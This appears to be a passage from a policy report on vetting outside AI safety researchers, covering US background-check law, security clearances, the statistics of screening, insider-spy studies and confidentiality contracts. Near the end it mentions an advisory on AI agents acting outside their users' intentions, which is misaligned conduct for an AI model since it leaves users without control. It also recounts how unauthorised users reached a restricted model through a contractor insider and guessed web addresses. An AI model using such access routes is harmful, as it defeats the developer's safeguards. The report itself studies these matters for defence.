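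Lyons wants Congress to override ICRAA and give technology companies federal authority to run foreign-influence checks on employees. Overriding only the state law would not achieve the secrecy Lyons wants, because the FCRA also requires employers to give applicants the report before rejecting them because of it. The FCRA's national-security exception covers only federal agencies. Without a new exception for companies, rejected applicants, including any real agents, would still have the right to a copy, and only successful applicants would lose it.

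Just Security proposes a narrower override that would lift only the relevant procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. It also suggests that the government could keep the counterintelligence information and send the company only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources, but the applicant would have even less to contest, since the company might not know the reasons for the recommendation. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel vetting among the kinds of assistance agencies may offer AI companies.

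The main argument for keeping the disclosure duty is that reports contain mistakes. A firm can merge the records of two people who share a name, and the person affected is often the only one who can tell. According to Reactionary International, a campaigning website, inaccuracies were widespread before the FCRA and people couldn't always check their own files. *Civil Code section 1786*, on Public.law, lists fairness, accuracy and relevance among the California legislature's aims for ICRAA.

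A foreign-influence report is probably more prone to error than a search for convictions, because it relies on inference about what a person's contacts mean. For example, according to Lyons's own testimony, researchers who join Chinese talent-recruitment programmes often don't know that the sponsoring organisation works for the Chinese government. A researcher who saw that finding in their report could explain how the invitation arrived and what they did when they learned more, but if the report stayed secret, they would lose the job without finding out why.

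Secrecy would also make discrimination harder to detect. The phrase "continuing contact with nationals" of a country covers anyone who phones their parents there. US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but a rejected applicant who can't see the reasons will struggle to prove discrimination. Lyons stresses that measures should target the Chinese party-state and not Chinese people, but it is difficult to verify that they do if nobody outside the company can read the reports.

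The dispute is part of a wider argument over federal and state privacy law. CalPrivacy (2026), California's privacy regulator, opposed a separate bill in Congress that would override many state privacy protections, and argued that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. Check My Ads (2026), an advocacy group, objected to bills that would cap damages in FCRA class actions at $500,000 and free some resellers of reports from liability for errors they pass on unchanged. If Congress weakened those remedies, a right to see the report would matter more, because an applicant could do less about a mistake after losing the job.

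The case for secrecy depends on where the information came from. If a screening firm works from published papers, patents and company registers, it has few sources to protect, and the company could show the applicant the findings and ask for an explanation. A narrow exception makes more sense for intelligence from a government source, which is harder to share.

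## Government security clearances and the institutes that require them

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a given level. Before the government decides, its investigators can search police and intelligence files and question people who know the applicant. Like most people in London or Washington, the Nairobi researcher can't simply get a clearance and show it to every organisation they want to work with.

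### From sponsorship to review

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. According to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, applicants in the United States need a federal agency or an approved contractor to sponsor them, and the sponsor must have a job that requires access. Britain also relies on sponsors, and *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the web page of the main British vetting provider, has a separate route for them. Governments ration clearances partly because investigations are expensive and partly because each additional person with access could leak information.

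American intelligence agencies start vetting an applicant only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. The applicant fills in a long form, the SF-86, with questions about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use, arrests and other matters. Investigators then check the applicant's credit, search other agencies' records and look into the applicant's past. Some agencies add a polygraph or a psychological examination. In the final step, called adjudication, an official weighs the evidence and grants or refuses the clearance.

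Review continues for as long as the person holds the clearance. American agencies used to reinvestigate people every few years, but they now mostly rely on continuous vetting, in which automated record searches alert security staff to events such as an arrest or a new debt. Some alerts take a long time to resolve. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports that about 984,000 contractor staff are enrolled, that their employers have no reliable timetable for resolving alerts, and that some people with open cases are still working in trusted positions. British officials rely more openly on colleagues. UK Security Vetting's *Existing clearance holders* describes vetting as a snapshot and makes the holder, their line manager and security staff responsible for maintaining confidence afterwards. This is hard for a manager who only sees a researcher on video.

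### The British and American levels

The British ladder has four main rungs. Strictly speaking, the lowest is a pre-employment check and not a clearance.

| Level | Typical reason for it | What the check adds to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline personnel security standard (BPSS)** | Any government job | Identity, right to work, recent employment, unspent convictions |
| **Counter-terrorist check (CTC)** | Work near people or sites at risk of attack, or with information useful to terrorists | A security questionnaire, spent convictions, MI5's records |
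| **Security check (SC)** | Regular access to SECRET material, or occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Credit and financial history |
| **Developed vetting (DV)** | Regular unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material | A full review of finances, a long interview, enquiries with referees |

The United States has three levels of security clearance, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak could do. Investigators rely mainly on records for a Secret clearance, but for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Some intelligence is further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), usually because it could reveal how an agency obtained it. Reading SCI requires separate approval, and job adverts use "TS/SCI" for a Top Secret clearance with that approval.

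About 3.7 million people held a US security clearance in late 2023, and about 1.26 million of those clearances were Top Secret, according to *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, a recruitment site's handbook.

### How American officials decide

Adjudicators apply the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017. The guidelines fit roughly under three of the five questions about trust, though several could fit under more than one.

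| Question | SEAD-4 guidelines |
|---|---|
| **Loyalty** | Allegiance to the United States; foreign preference; outside activities |
| **Exposure to pressure** | Foreign influence; sexual behaviour; financial considerations |
| **Discretion** | Personal conduct; alcohol consumption; drug involvement; psychological conditions; criminal conduct; handling protected information; use of information technology |

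Investigators check identity before adjudication starts. None of the adjudicative guidelines covers competence, so a clearance is not evidence that someone can do AI research.

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. SEAD-4 then requires the adjudicator to judge the "whole person", considering how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, whether they acted freely, whether they have changed, and whether it is likely to happen again. An applicant who took drugs once at 19 and wrote it on the form is in a much better position than one who did the same and left it off, because the lie raises a separate concern under personal conduct. Adjudicators resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, so an applicant can be denied a clearance without proof of wrongdoing.

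Two of the guidelines apply most directly to a hypothetical researcher in Boston who is an American citizen, grew up in Kenya, still has a Kenyan passport and phones their parents in Nairobi every week.

Under the *foreign influence* guideline, the adjudicator asks whether the family tie creates a heightened risk that somebody could pressure or manipulate the researcher. Weekly calls are too frequent to dismiss as casual contact. But if the parents are retired teachers, and the researcher has a spouse, a house and fifteen years of work in Boston, the adjudicator may well decide that a conflict is unlikely. If a brother then joins a foreign intelligence service, or the parents move to a country whose government threatens emigrants' relatives, the same calls become a serious problem even though the researcher's own conduct hasn't changed.

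*Foreign preference* is about whether the researcher acts as though they put another country first. Dual citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone, but hiding the Kenyan passport from security officials or using it to enter the United States would raise a concern. Affection for one's parents doesn't count as foreign preference. The researcher could therefore fully satisfy the adjudicator on loyalty and still lose the clearance because of what someone might do to their family.

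### What the AI institutes ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, sets its vetting requirements post by post. Some roles need no national security vetting, according to UK AISI's *Careers* page, but its *Expression of Interest* for technical researchers still requires successful candidates to pass a criminal-record check and meet the baseline personnel security standard. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, and it asks for higher levels of clearance only by exception.

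One exception is a security engineer who would build the institute's systems for managing identities, passwords and isolated test environments. That engineer could presumably weaken the protection around every model the institute tests. UK AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert, which closed in July 2026, makes the appointment conditional on a security check, but applicants don't need to have one already because the institute will sponsor them. The institute normally expects five years' residence in Britain for this post, although its careers page lists two or more years as usual for the same check. The page also lists a residence period for developed vetting, so some posts presumably require it.

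AISI's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the standards agency. For one post testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks, NIST considers only people with a current TS/SCI clearance because, it says, the job requires immediate access to classified intelligence. This condition is much harder to meet than AISI's, since even a skilled security researcher can't meet it by agreeing to an investigation if no agency or contractor has ever sponsored them.

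NIST also specifies SCI for a scientist on the centre's chemical and biological security team, who would design tests of language models. Another advert, for someone to evaluate specialised biological AI models, doesn't mention a clearance among the NIST qualifications. The job may still need one, since federal adverts often state the clearance separately.

The centre wants such high clearances even though its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead *unclassified* evaluations. The holder of its cyber post has to compare what a model can do with what real attackers do, and to brief senior officials from across the government and others who work on national security. The clearance is therefore probably more for intelligence about attackers than for the model, which belongs to a company and usually isn't classified.

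Outside researchers have some other ways to work with government. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profit groups. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines temporary routes into government and finds a drawback in each. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of borrowing someone, but not from a for-profit company. Company staff can take expert and consultant appointments, but they can't then do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A appointments have a wider scope but no cost-sharing, and government pay is far below what AI companies offer. If the work needs a clearance, an appointment like these could give an outside researcher the sponsor they lack.

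### How long it takes

The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees US federal vetting, publishes the latest government-wide clearance times in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. These run from when an agency starts collecting an applicant's information to the date it records a decision, and they exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal investigations, has given separate contractor averages that include every case, and ClearanceJobs reported these in 2026. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA, updated its times on 26 November 2026.

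| Group | Level | Latest time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government-wide, January to March 2026, fastest 90% | Moderate risk, including Secret | 85 days | 40 days |
| Same | High risk, including Top Secret | 148 days | 75 days |
| US contractors, all cases | Secret | 197 days | Not given |
| Same | Top Secret | 243 days | Not given |
| Australia, last 12 months | Baseline | 21 days | 20 days |
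| Same | Negative Vetting 1 | 70 days | 70 days |

The American rows cover different groups and use different counting methods, so contractors don't necessarily wait 95 days longer for Top Secret than everyone else. For researchers who have relatives abroad or have spent years overseas, the all-cases average is probably the better guide, because complicated cases like theirs are likely to be among the slowest tenth. Intelligence agencies quote nine to twelve months for their whole process, and warn that already having a clearance may not speed it up.

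For contractors, the longest part of getting a Top Secret clearance is the adjudication, which averages 126 days after an investigation that averages 97. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reports that DCSA is working to have AI make very small decisions and pass them up to a human. The "hours" in the title can describe only part of the process at the moment, since the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days in the same quarter.

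These numbers may be unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by the US government's auditor, GAO, found significant problems with the reliability of clearance data. The Performance Accountability Council's publications for April to June 2026 also give different figures. The main report puts the fastest 90% of high-risk investigations at 67 days, while the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* puts high-risk investigations at 60. The supplement also shows DCSA's queue growing from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000, so waits could lengthen again.

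About 80% of the people the US government vets start work before the final decision, after a preliminary one based on fingerprints, a form that raises no concerns and a few quick searches. Only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. Starting work doesn't by itself give someone access to classified information, so a new researcher might spend the first months on unclassified tests.

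British ministers have been less forthcoming about how long vetting takes. When Members of Parliament asked what share of counter-terrorist and security checks finished within 25 days, Jarvis (2025), in *Government Departments*, answered for the Cabinet Office that UK Security Vetting was meeting its agreed targets. Jarvis gave the same answer about developed vetting within 95 days. Officials review those targets regularly, so applicants can't infer from these answers how long their own checks will take. Meeting the targets does suggest that the service has improved since November 2022, when it had 23% fewer staff than it thought it needed, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023).

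### Why a cleared researcher still can't take the work home

A clearance covers only the person. To work on classified material, that person also needs a reason to see the particular document, as well as a government-approved room and computer. American agencies keep sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in specially built rooms, and staff normally leave their phones outside. An ordinary flat has visitors, thin walls and a home internet connection, however trustworthy the occupant is. A few senior officials have had approved rooms at home, but an institute is unlikely to build one for a visiting fellow.

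Remote work is possible only on the unclassified part of a job. At AISI this part seems to be large, since the institute offers hybrid working and occasional remote work abroad. Most of the sensitive material that AI companies hold isn't classified either, and a clearance doesn't entitle anyone to see it. Clearance rules also don't cover whether a researcher may open an unreleased model at home, so the company has to make its own rule.

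People who work for a contractor face an extra step because the company needs approval too. In the United States, an agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors the company for a "facility clearance", based on a contract that involves classified information. The company's security officer can then request clearances for the employees who need access for that contract. Self-employed consultants depend on whoever hires them to sponsor their clearance.

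This arrangement leaves out much of AI safety. An independent testing group with no classified contract can't sponsor its evaluators. An AI company with one can sponsor the engineers who work on it, but it can't sponsor the rest of its staff as a general precaution, even if they handle model weights all day.

Clearances from other countries can sometimes help with vetting. Just Security explains that American arms-export rules allow certain transfers of technical data to an organisation abroad if it relies on its own government's clearance or screens employees for worrying foreign contacts. Those rules cover defence technology, but an AI company could similarly give weight to a British evaluator's security check, for example.

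### The offer in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, could lead to some government help for companies in this position. It gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure their most advanced AI. The partnerships *may* include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats, and joint exercises in attacking AI systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, stresses that participation is voluntary.

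The offer is vague about what help agencies would give. An agency might train a company's security team, or it might check names against intelligence files and return a warning. Only the name checks would give companies something they can't buy, and they could also cover people the clearance system never will, such as a contractor in Nairobi. However, the memorandum doesn't guarantee anyone a clearance, and agencies have to carry it out within existing law, so the notice and disclosure duties on background reports still apply.

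If the government plans to refuse a clearance to a contractor's employee, the employee normally gets a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing. The memorandum doesn't guarantee either one to a person whom a company rejects after a name check.

No agency or company appears to have announced any vetting help under the memorandum, though both would have reasons to keep it private. The public results of cooperation are in other areas. In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes months of private talks in which AI companies told the NSA about their progress towards breaking encryption, and reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. Some intelligence officials feared that China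 might steal the encryption work. But VandeHei writes that the companies still secure and police themselves, which presumably includes deciding which of their staff to trust with the encryption work.

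## How well screening predicts who will betray a trust

A background check or clearance investigation covers a person's past, but the organisation wants to know what the person will do next. People who would steal a model or sell a secret are also presumably rare among applicants. When their share of the applicants, called the base rate, is very low, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate check are honest, and a pass adds little to what the organisation could already assume.

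### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose 1,000 people apply to work remotely on unreleased models, and two of them are hostile. The organisation's check catches half of the hostile applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

The check flags one of the two hostile applicants and about 50 of the 998 honest ones. A flagged applicant has only about a 2% chance of being hostile, though that is ten times the 0.2% chance for a random applicant. The other hostile applicant passes along with about 948 honest people, so the chance that someone who passes is hostile is about 0.1%.

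Bayes's rule gives the same answer for any numbers. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how common it is among trustworthy people divided by how common it is among untrustworthy ones. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, because it is equally common in both groups. Before the check, the odds that an applicant is trustworthy are 998 to 2, or 499 to 1. Since 95% of trustworthy applicants and 50% of untrustworthy ones pass, a pass has a ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, and raises the odds to about 948 to 1. A flag has a ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, and lowers the odds from 499 to 1 to about 50 to 1.

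The value of a pass depends almost entirely on the share of hostile applicants the check misses. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 5% to 0.5% would spare about 45 honest applicants but raise the ratio for a pass only from 1.9 to 1.99. The check would have to catch about 90% of hostile applicants to make those who pass ten times safer than the original pool.

A second check can help only if it brings new information. The ratios of two independent checks of this quality would multiply to about 3.6. If the second firm searches the same court records as the first, its check adds almost nothing, and an infiltrator who prepared for the first search is also ready for the second.

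The same check would be much more reliable in a group with a higher share of hostile people. If 100 of the 1,000 people were hostile, it would flag 50 of them and 45 honest people, so more than half of those flagged would be hostile. A check that is poor for routine screening may therefore be useful in an investigation, for example when somebody has copied a file that only ten people could open.

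### Foreign ties as evidence

Screeners often treat foreign ties as a warning sign, but identified spies are rare among both foreign-born and native-born people. The Cato Institute (2021) calculated the yearly chance, from 1990 to 2019, that someone in the United States committed espionage or a related crime and was identified. It was about 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people and 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans. Some of this sixfold difference may arise because investigators look harder at foreigners. Both rates must be higher among people with sensitive access, since the figures cover whole populations, including children and people with no access to secrets. Even so, an employer who turned away everyone born abroad would reject a huge number of honest people for each spy it avoided.

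*Treason 101*, an American guide to espionage cases, reports that 39% of Americans arrested for espionage had foreign ties, and treats this as support for examining such ties in background investigations. How much a foreign tie raises the odds of disloyalty also depends on how common such ties are among loyal colleagues in similar jobs. A tie would triple the odds if 13% of those colleagues had one, but would be no evidence if 39% did.

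### The polygraph study

The most careful public treatment of this problem is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It examined whether the US Department of Energy should screen its laboratory staff with a polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions. An AI company is unlikely to give a remote contractor a polygraph, but the council stressed that its calculations apply to any test of similar accuracy, and it found no alternative shown to be more accurate.

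The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumed the polygraph had an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It thought this accuracy was higher than any agency could expect in practice. An agency still has to choose a threshold, meaning how strong a reaction counts as a fail.

| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
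| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, the agency has to investigate or sideline about 200 loyal people for each spy it catches. With the lenient one, it leaves most of its staff alone but passes eight of the ten spies, so the chance that an employee is a spy falls only from 0.10% before screening to 0.08% among those who pass. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so no setting avoids both.

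The real polygraph is probably worse than this. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies in which examiners asked about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. A question such as "did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. In screening, the examiner has to ask broader questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information, and both people may be unsure what counts. The council found only one field study directly relevant to screening job applicants, and it was flawed. People can also learn to alter the reactions the machine records, and a trained agent has the strongest reason to do so.

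Some agencies seem to have chosen lenient thresholds. The National Research Council cites 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs by the Department of Defense, of which 290 (about 3%) produced a significant reaction or substantive information. The council estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests during 15 years of spying. Yet its discussions with federal officials suggested a widespread belief that a person who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. An agency that believes this may relax its other precautions and end up less secure than without the test.

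Taking every fail seriously also causes harm. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were effectively suspended for years. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. The Department of Energy later cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people produces fewer false positives (trustworthy people wrongly flagged), but it doesn't make any single fail more believable unless spies are more common in the smaller group.

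### When insiders turned

The arithmetic so far assumes that hostile people are already hostile when they apply, but most known insiders were not. NPSA reports that 76% of the insider cases in a 2013 CPNI study were self-initiated, meaning the person saw an opportunity after starting the job, while only 6% involved deliberate infiltration. Someone else presumably recruited or pressured the remaining 18% after they joined. NPSA doesn't give the number of cases, so it is hard to judge how precise the 6% is.

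If the same split held for AI safety, a check that caught half of all infiltrators would prevent about 3% of insider cases. It might also prevent some others by revealing a weakness that someone could later exploit, such as heavy debt. But most of the people who later did harm would have had no hostile plan when they were checked.

PERSEREC, a research centre in the US Department of Defense, has collected information on American spies for decades, mainly from public sources. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 people. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209, including some who escaped conviction because they defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors.

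By Herbig's count, 138 of the 209, or about two-thirds, held a security clearance when they began spying. They had passed government checks much more thorough than any an AI company can buy. People without a clearance rarely get near classified material, so the two-thirds figure is not the rate at which clearances fail. Many of the 62 who had no clearance relied on an accomplice with access, or on what they remembered from an earlier job.

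Herbig also separates volunteers from recruits. About 60% of the 67 people who began spying after 1990 volunteered, but this category records who made the first approach, not when the person first thought of spying. Half of them were 40 or older when they began, a rough hint that many were established employees who turned, although some may have been new to their jobs. *A Guide to the Psychology of Espionage* (2014), which cites the 2002 study, also describes turning after hiring as more common than taking a job with a hidden intention to spy.

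One of the late cases was Benjamin Bishop, a retired army officer working as a defence contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance. At 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference, began a relationship with her, and passed her classified information. Clearance rules required him to report foreign contacts, and he gave a masculine version of her name on the forms. A check years earlier could not have found the relationship, because they had not yet met.

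Events at work can matter as much as those at home. The US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity centre, studied 49 cases of computer sabotage and found that negative events at work had triggered most of them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005). Most of the saboteurs attacked remotely, and only 43% still had authorised access at the time. For the rest, closing old accounts promptly would probably have done more than another interview question.

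### Who is missing from the studies

All of these studies share a bias, because researchers can only count insiders whom somebody noticed. Schneier (2005) raised this objection to the sabotage study in *Insider Threats*, noting that a disrupted network is far more noticeable than a theft.

The PERSEREC database shows how long detection can take. Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covered 173 people, and some of the 36 people added to the database by 2015 had begun spying much earlier. Cuban intelligence recruited one of them, Marta Velazquez, in 1983 while she was a graduate student. Velazquez recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, and in 1985 the two travelled secretly to Cuba for training that included practice polygraphs. Both went on to careers in the US government. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba and spied for 17 years. The public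 did not learn of Velazquez's role until 2013.

Kendall Myers took a similar route. Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He found one at the State Department, and the couple spied for about 30 years. By contrast, only 18% of the people who began spying after 1990 lasted five years or more. Training like Velazquez's also makes an infiltrator especially hard to catch through screening.

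The studies also leave out people who were rejected by screening or deterred by it from applying. Infiltration could be rare in the British data because few people attempt it, or because screening stops most of those who do. An organisation that dropped its checks because only 6% of known insiders were infiltrators might see that share rise.

### The case for screening anyway

Deterrence is the hardest benefit to measure. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably discourages some people from applying or from breaking rules, and that it prompts some confessions. These effects depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. The council also found strikingly little scientific evidence about what produces deterrence. Checks probably deter opportunists more than intelligence services, which can spend months preparing an applicant and send another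 if the first fails.

Screening does better with false claims about the past, such as an invented degree, because the employer doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. Lesser dishonesty is also far more common than spying. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath et al., 2019) cites research suggesting that 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers to look better. If distortion is that common, slight exaggeration is weak evidence of anything. An invented employer is much stronger evidence, because few honest people would invent one.

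Checks can also identify people who are vulnerable to pressure. The organisation might then withhold the most sensitive access from them or help them resolve whatever makes them vulnerable. It is uncertain how much betrayal this prevents. Herbig found that money was a motive for 28% of the Americans who began spying after 1990, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s, and that 68% of the later group received no payment. A credit check would therefore miss much of what drives people to spy. It also can't detect a debt that someone runs up after joining.

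Personality tests have similar limits. Baweja and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed nine experts for the Department of Defense, which was considering psychological screening for all its applicants. They found solid evidence that traits such as narcissism are related to insider attacks, but most people with those traits never commit one. One security-focused assessment takes a clinician at least three hours per person, or at least 3,000 hours for the 1,000 applicants in the example. Baweja and colleagues judged universal screening premature and recommended concentrating on the riskiest posts and reassessing people when colleagues or managers report a concern, since a person's risk changes over time.

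The strongest practical argument for screening is that an organisation can investigate a flagged candidate instead of rejecting them. Doctors often use imperfect tests to decide who needs a better one, and the National Research Council wanted agencies that kept the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. But it warned that there was no more accurate test to follow a failed polygraph. Many findings in a background check are easier to resolve. If a criminal record seems to match the Nairobi researcher, the organisation can compare birth dates and ask the researcher about it.

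In the example, spending a day investigating each of the 51 flagged people would take 51 days of work and have some chance of exposing one hostile applicant. That seems worthwhile if the job involves unredacted biological results, but not if it involves only redacted transcripts. The organisation would lose much more by rejecting all 51, because 50 of them are honest researchers and it may not be able to replace some of them.

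Even a good screening result goes out of date. In the RUSI commentary on personnel security, Martin notes that British policy requires a formal review of a security check only after ten years. Monitoring has to cover any changes in the meantime.

### The missing evidence on AI researchers

No published study appears to have followed AI researchers from vetting to their later conduct, so nobody knows what share of applicants are hostile or what share of those any company's checks would catch. The 0.2% in the example could be far too high or too low. For comparison, the National Research Council counted one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, though it assumed that others had gone undetected elsewhere.

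The older studies may not apply well to remote AI researchers. Everyone in Herbig's database was an American citizen, and most passed or tried to pass national defence information to a foreign government, so a Kenyan contractor who sold training methods to a rival company would not be in it. The database also concentrates on espionage, but the National Research Council thought that telling secrets to unauthorised people, including "pillow talk", was probably far more common. A history of carelessness with confidential material might predict such leaks better than a criminal record does, but nobody seems to have tested this on AI researchers.

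Companies hold some of the data needed to measure how well screening works. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes confidential reports to regulators that would include security violations and insider-risk statistics, which goes beyond current practice. If several companies reported in the same format, a regulator could at least compare how many people each company screened, how many it flagged, and how many of those who passed later broke the rules.

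The numbers would still be small. If a company had 5,000 staff and no known betrayals, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000 by the usual statistical rule of thumb, assuming it noticed every case. Impostors are easier to study, because a company could send test applicants with false papers through its hiring process and count how many got through. It has no comparable way to test whether its checks identify honest applicants who will betray it years later.

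## Confidentiality agreements and contracts for outside researchers

After the checks, an organisation normally asks the researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement, or nondisclosure agreement, which is a contract that forbids disclosure of specified information. The agreement gives honest people clear rules, and it gives the organisation a legal claim against anyone who breaks them, provided it can find that person and prove what happened. A signature is almost worthless as evidence of good character, because honest and hostile applicants both sign.

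### Going through an agreement

In 2024 Anthropic took on a researcher from a separate non-profit as a contractor so that the researcher could experiment on its models with employee-level access. The company let the researcher publish the contract's confidentiality section, which follows common American wording. Suppose the Nairobi researcher signs the same terms in return for request (b), the use of an unreleased model.

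Confidential information under these terms is anything "not generally known or available outside the Company". It includes other firms' secrets entrusted to Anthropic and whatever the researcher creates while doing the work, including their own findings. The duty of confidentiality ends only when the information becomes widely known through no wrongful act by the researcher or anyone else who had promised secrecy. If an employee leaked a document to a newspaper, the researcher arguably still couldn't discuss it. Many agreements make an exception for ideas the researcher already had or later develops independently, but this section has no explicit one. A researcher who has already published on model testing should ask for this exception, and their dated posts would help prove what they knew beforehand.

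Such a wide definition is hard to comply with because it covers a colleague's salary as well as a dangerous biological result. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models for several developers, sorts information more finely. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of information, and staff label documents and chat channels by level. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is.

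The *permitted use* terms let the researcher use the information only "for the benefit of the Company", and only as far as the work requires. These terms suit a programmer fixing a tool but poorly suit an outside evaluator, because an honest evaluation may embarrass the company. An evaluator's contract should therefore name the evaluation and any public report as permitted purposes.

The researcher may not share confidential information with anyone without written permission each time. "Anyone" includes a partner, a co-author, and another company's chatbot, such as when the researcher pastes in a confidential transcript to get a summary. METR warns its staff that even saying they don't have access to a model reveals information by exclusion, and it practises answering awkward questions with new recruits in one-to-one training.

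On *security*, the researcher must keep the information "in strictest confidence" and not make unauthorised copies. The section has no rules about devices, so a contractor using an old laptop in a shared flat could sign it without knowing how to protect the information. METR's own staff need a phishing-resistant login and, for most services, a pre-approved device. The contract should either list requirements like these or require the organisation to supply the device.

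Some recent agreements avoid the problem by bringing outside researchers into the company. Anthropic gave a six-person METR team company hardware and a place to work, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) include a secure on-site environment. These arrangements would be of little use to a researcher who can't travel to the company, such as one who can't leave Nairobi.

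*Publication* also needs written permission because the researcher's own results are confidential. The section sets no deadline for answering a request. A researcher who needs publications to get the next job should negotiate a deadline and a list of acceptable reasons for refusal. Some delay is reasonable when a paper describes an unfixed flaw. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication.

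If the organisation hires a firm instead of a person, it has to make the firm impose equivalent duties on its staff and subcontractors, who may be numerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used Anthropic's human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. They generated about 133 million exchanges, or nearly 2,700 each on average.

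When the work ends, contracts usually require the researcher to return or delete the material and certify that they have done so. The organisation can't check for a second copy on a drive in another country, and the researcher will still know any training methods they remember. OpenAI's protocols for assessors also include "cool off periods", presumably to keep people from moving straight to a competitor. California courts generally won't enforce contracts that bar people from working for a rival, so organisations need to be careful with such terms there.

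The usual remedies for a breach are to end access, seek a court order against further disclosure, and sue for damages. All three work poorly for dangerous information. A court order comes too late once a file is public, and damages compensate the company only for its own loss. If unredacted biological results helped someone make a weapon, the worst of the harm would fall on people who aren't parties to the contract.

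### The Mythos leak

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to about 50 organisations for defensive work. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that members of a private Discord channel that collects information on unreleased models had gained access on the day of the announcement. They had used the model regularly since then and showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

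The group apparently got in with help from a person employed by one of Anthropic's contractors and by guessing the model's web address from the way Anthropic named its other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that the group learned those naming habits from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI-training start-up. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

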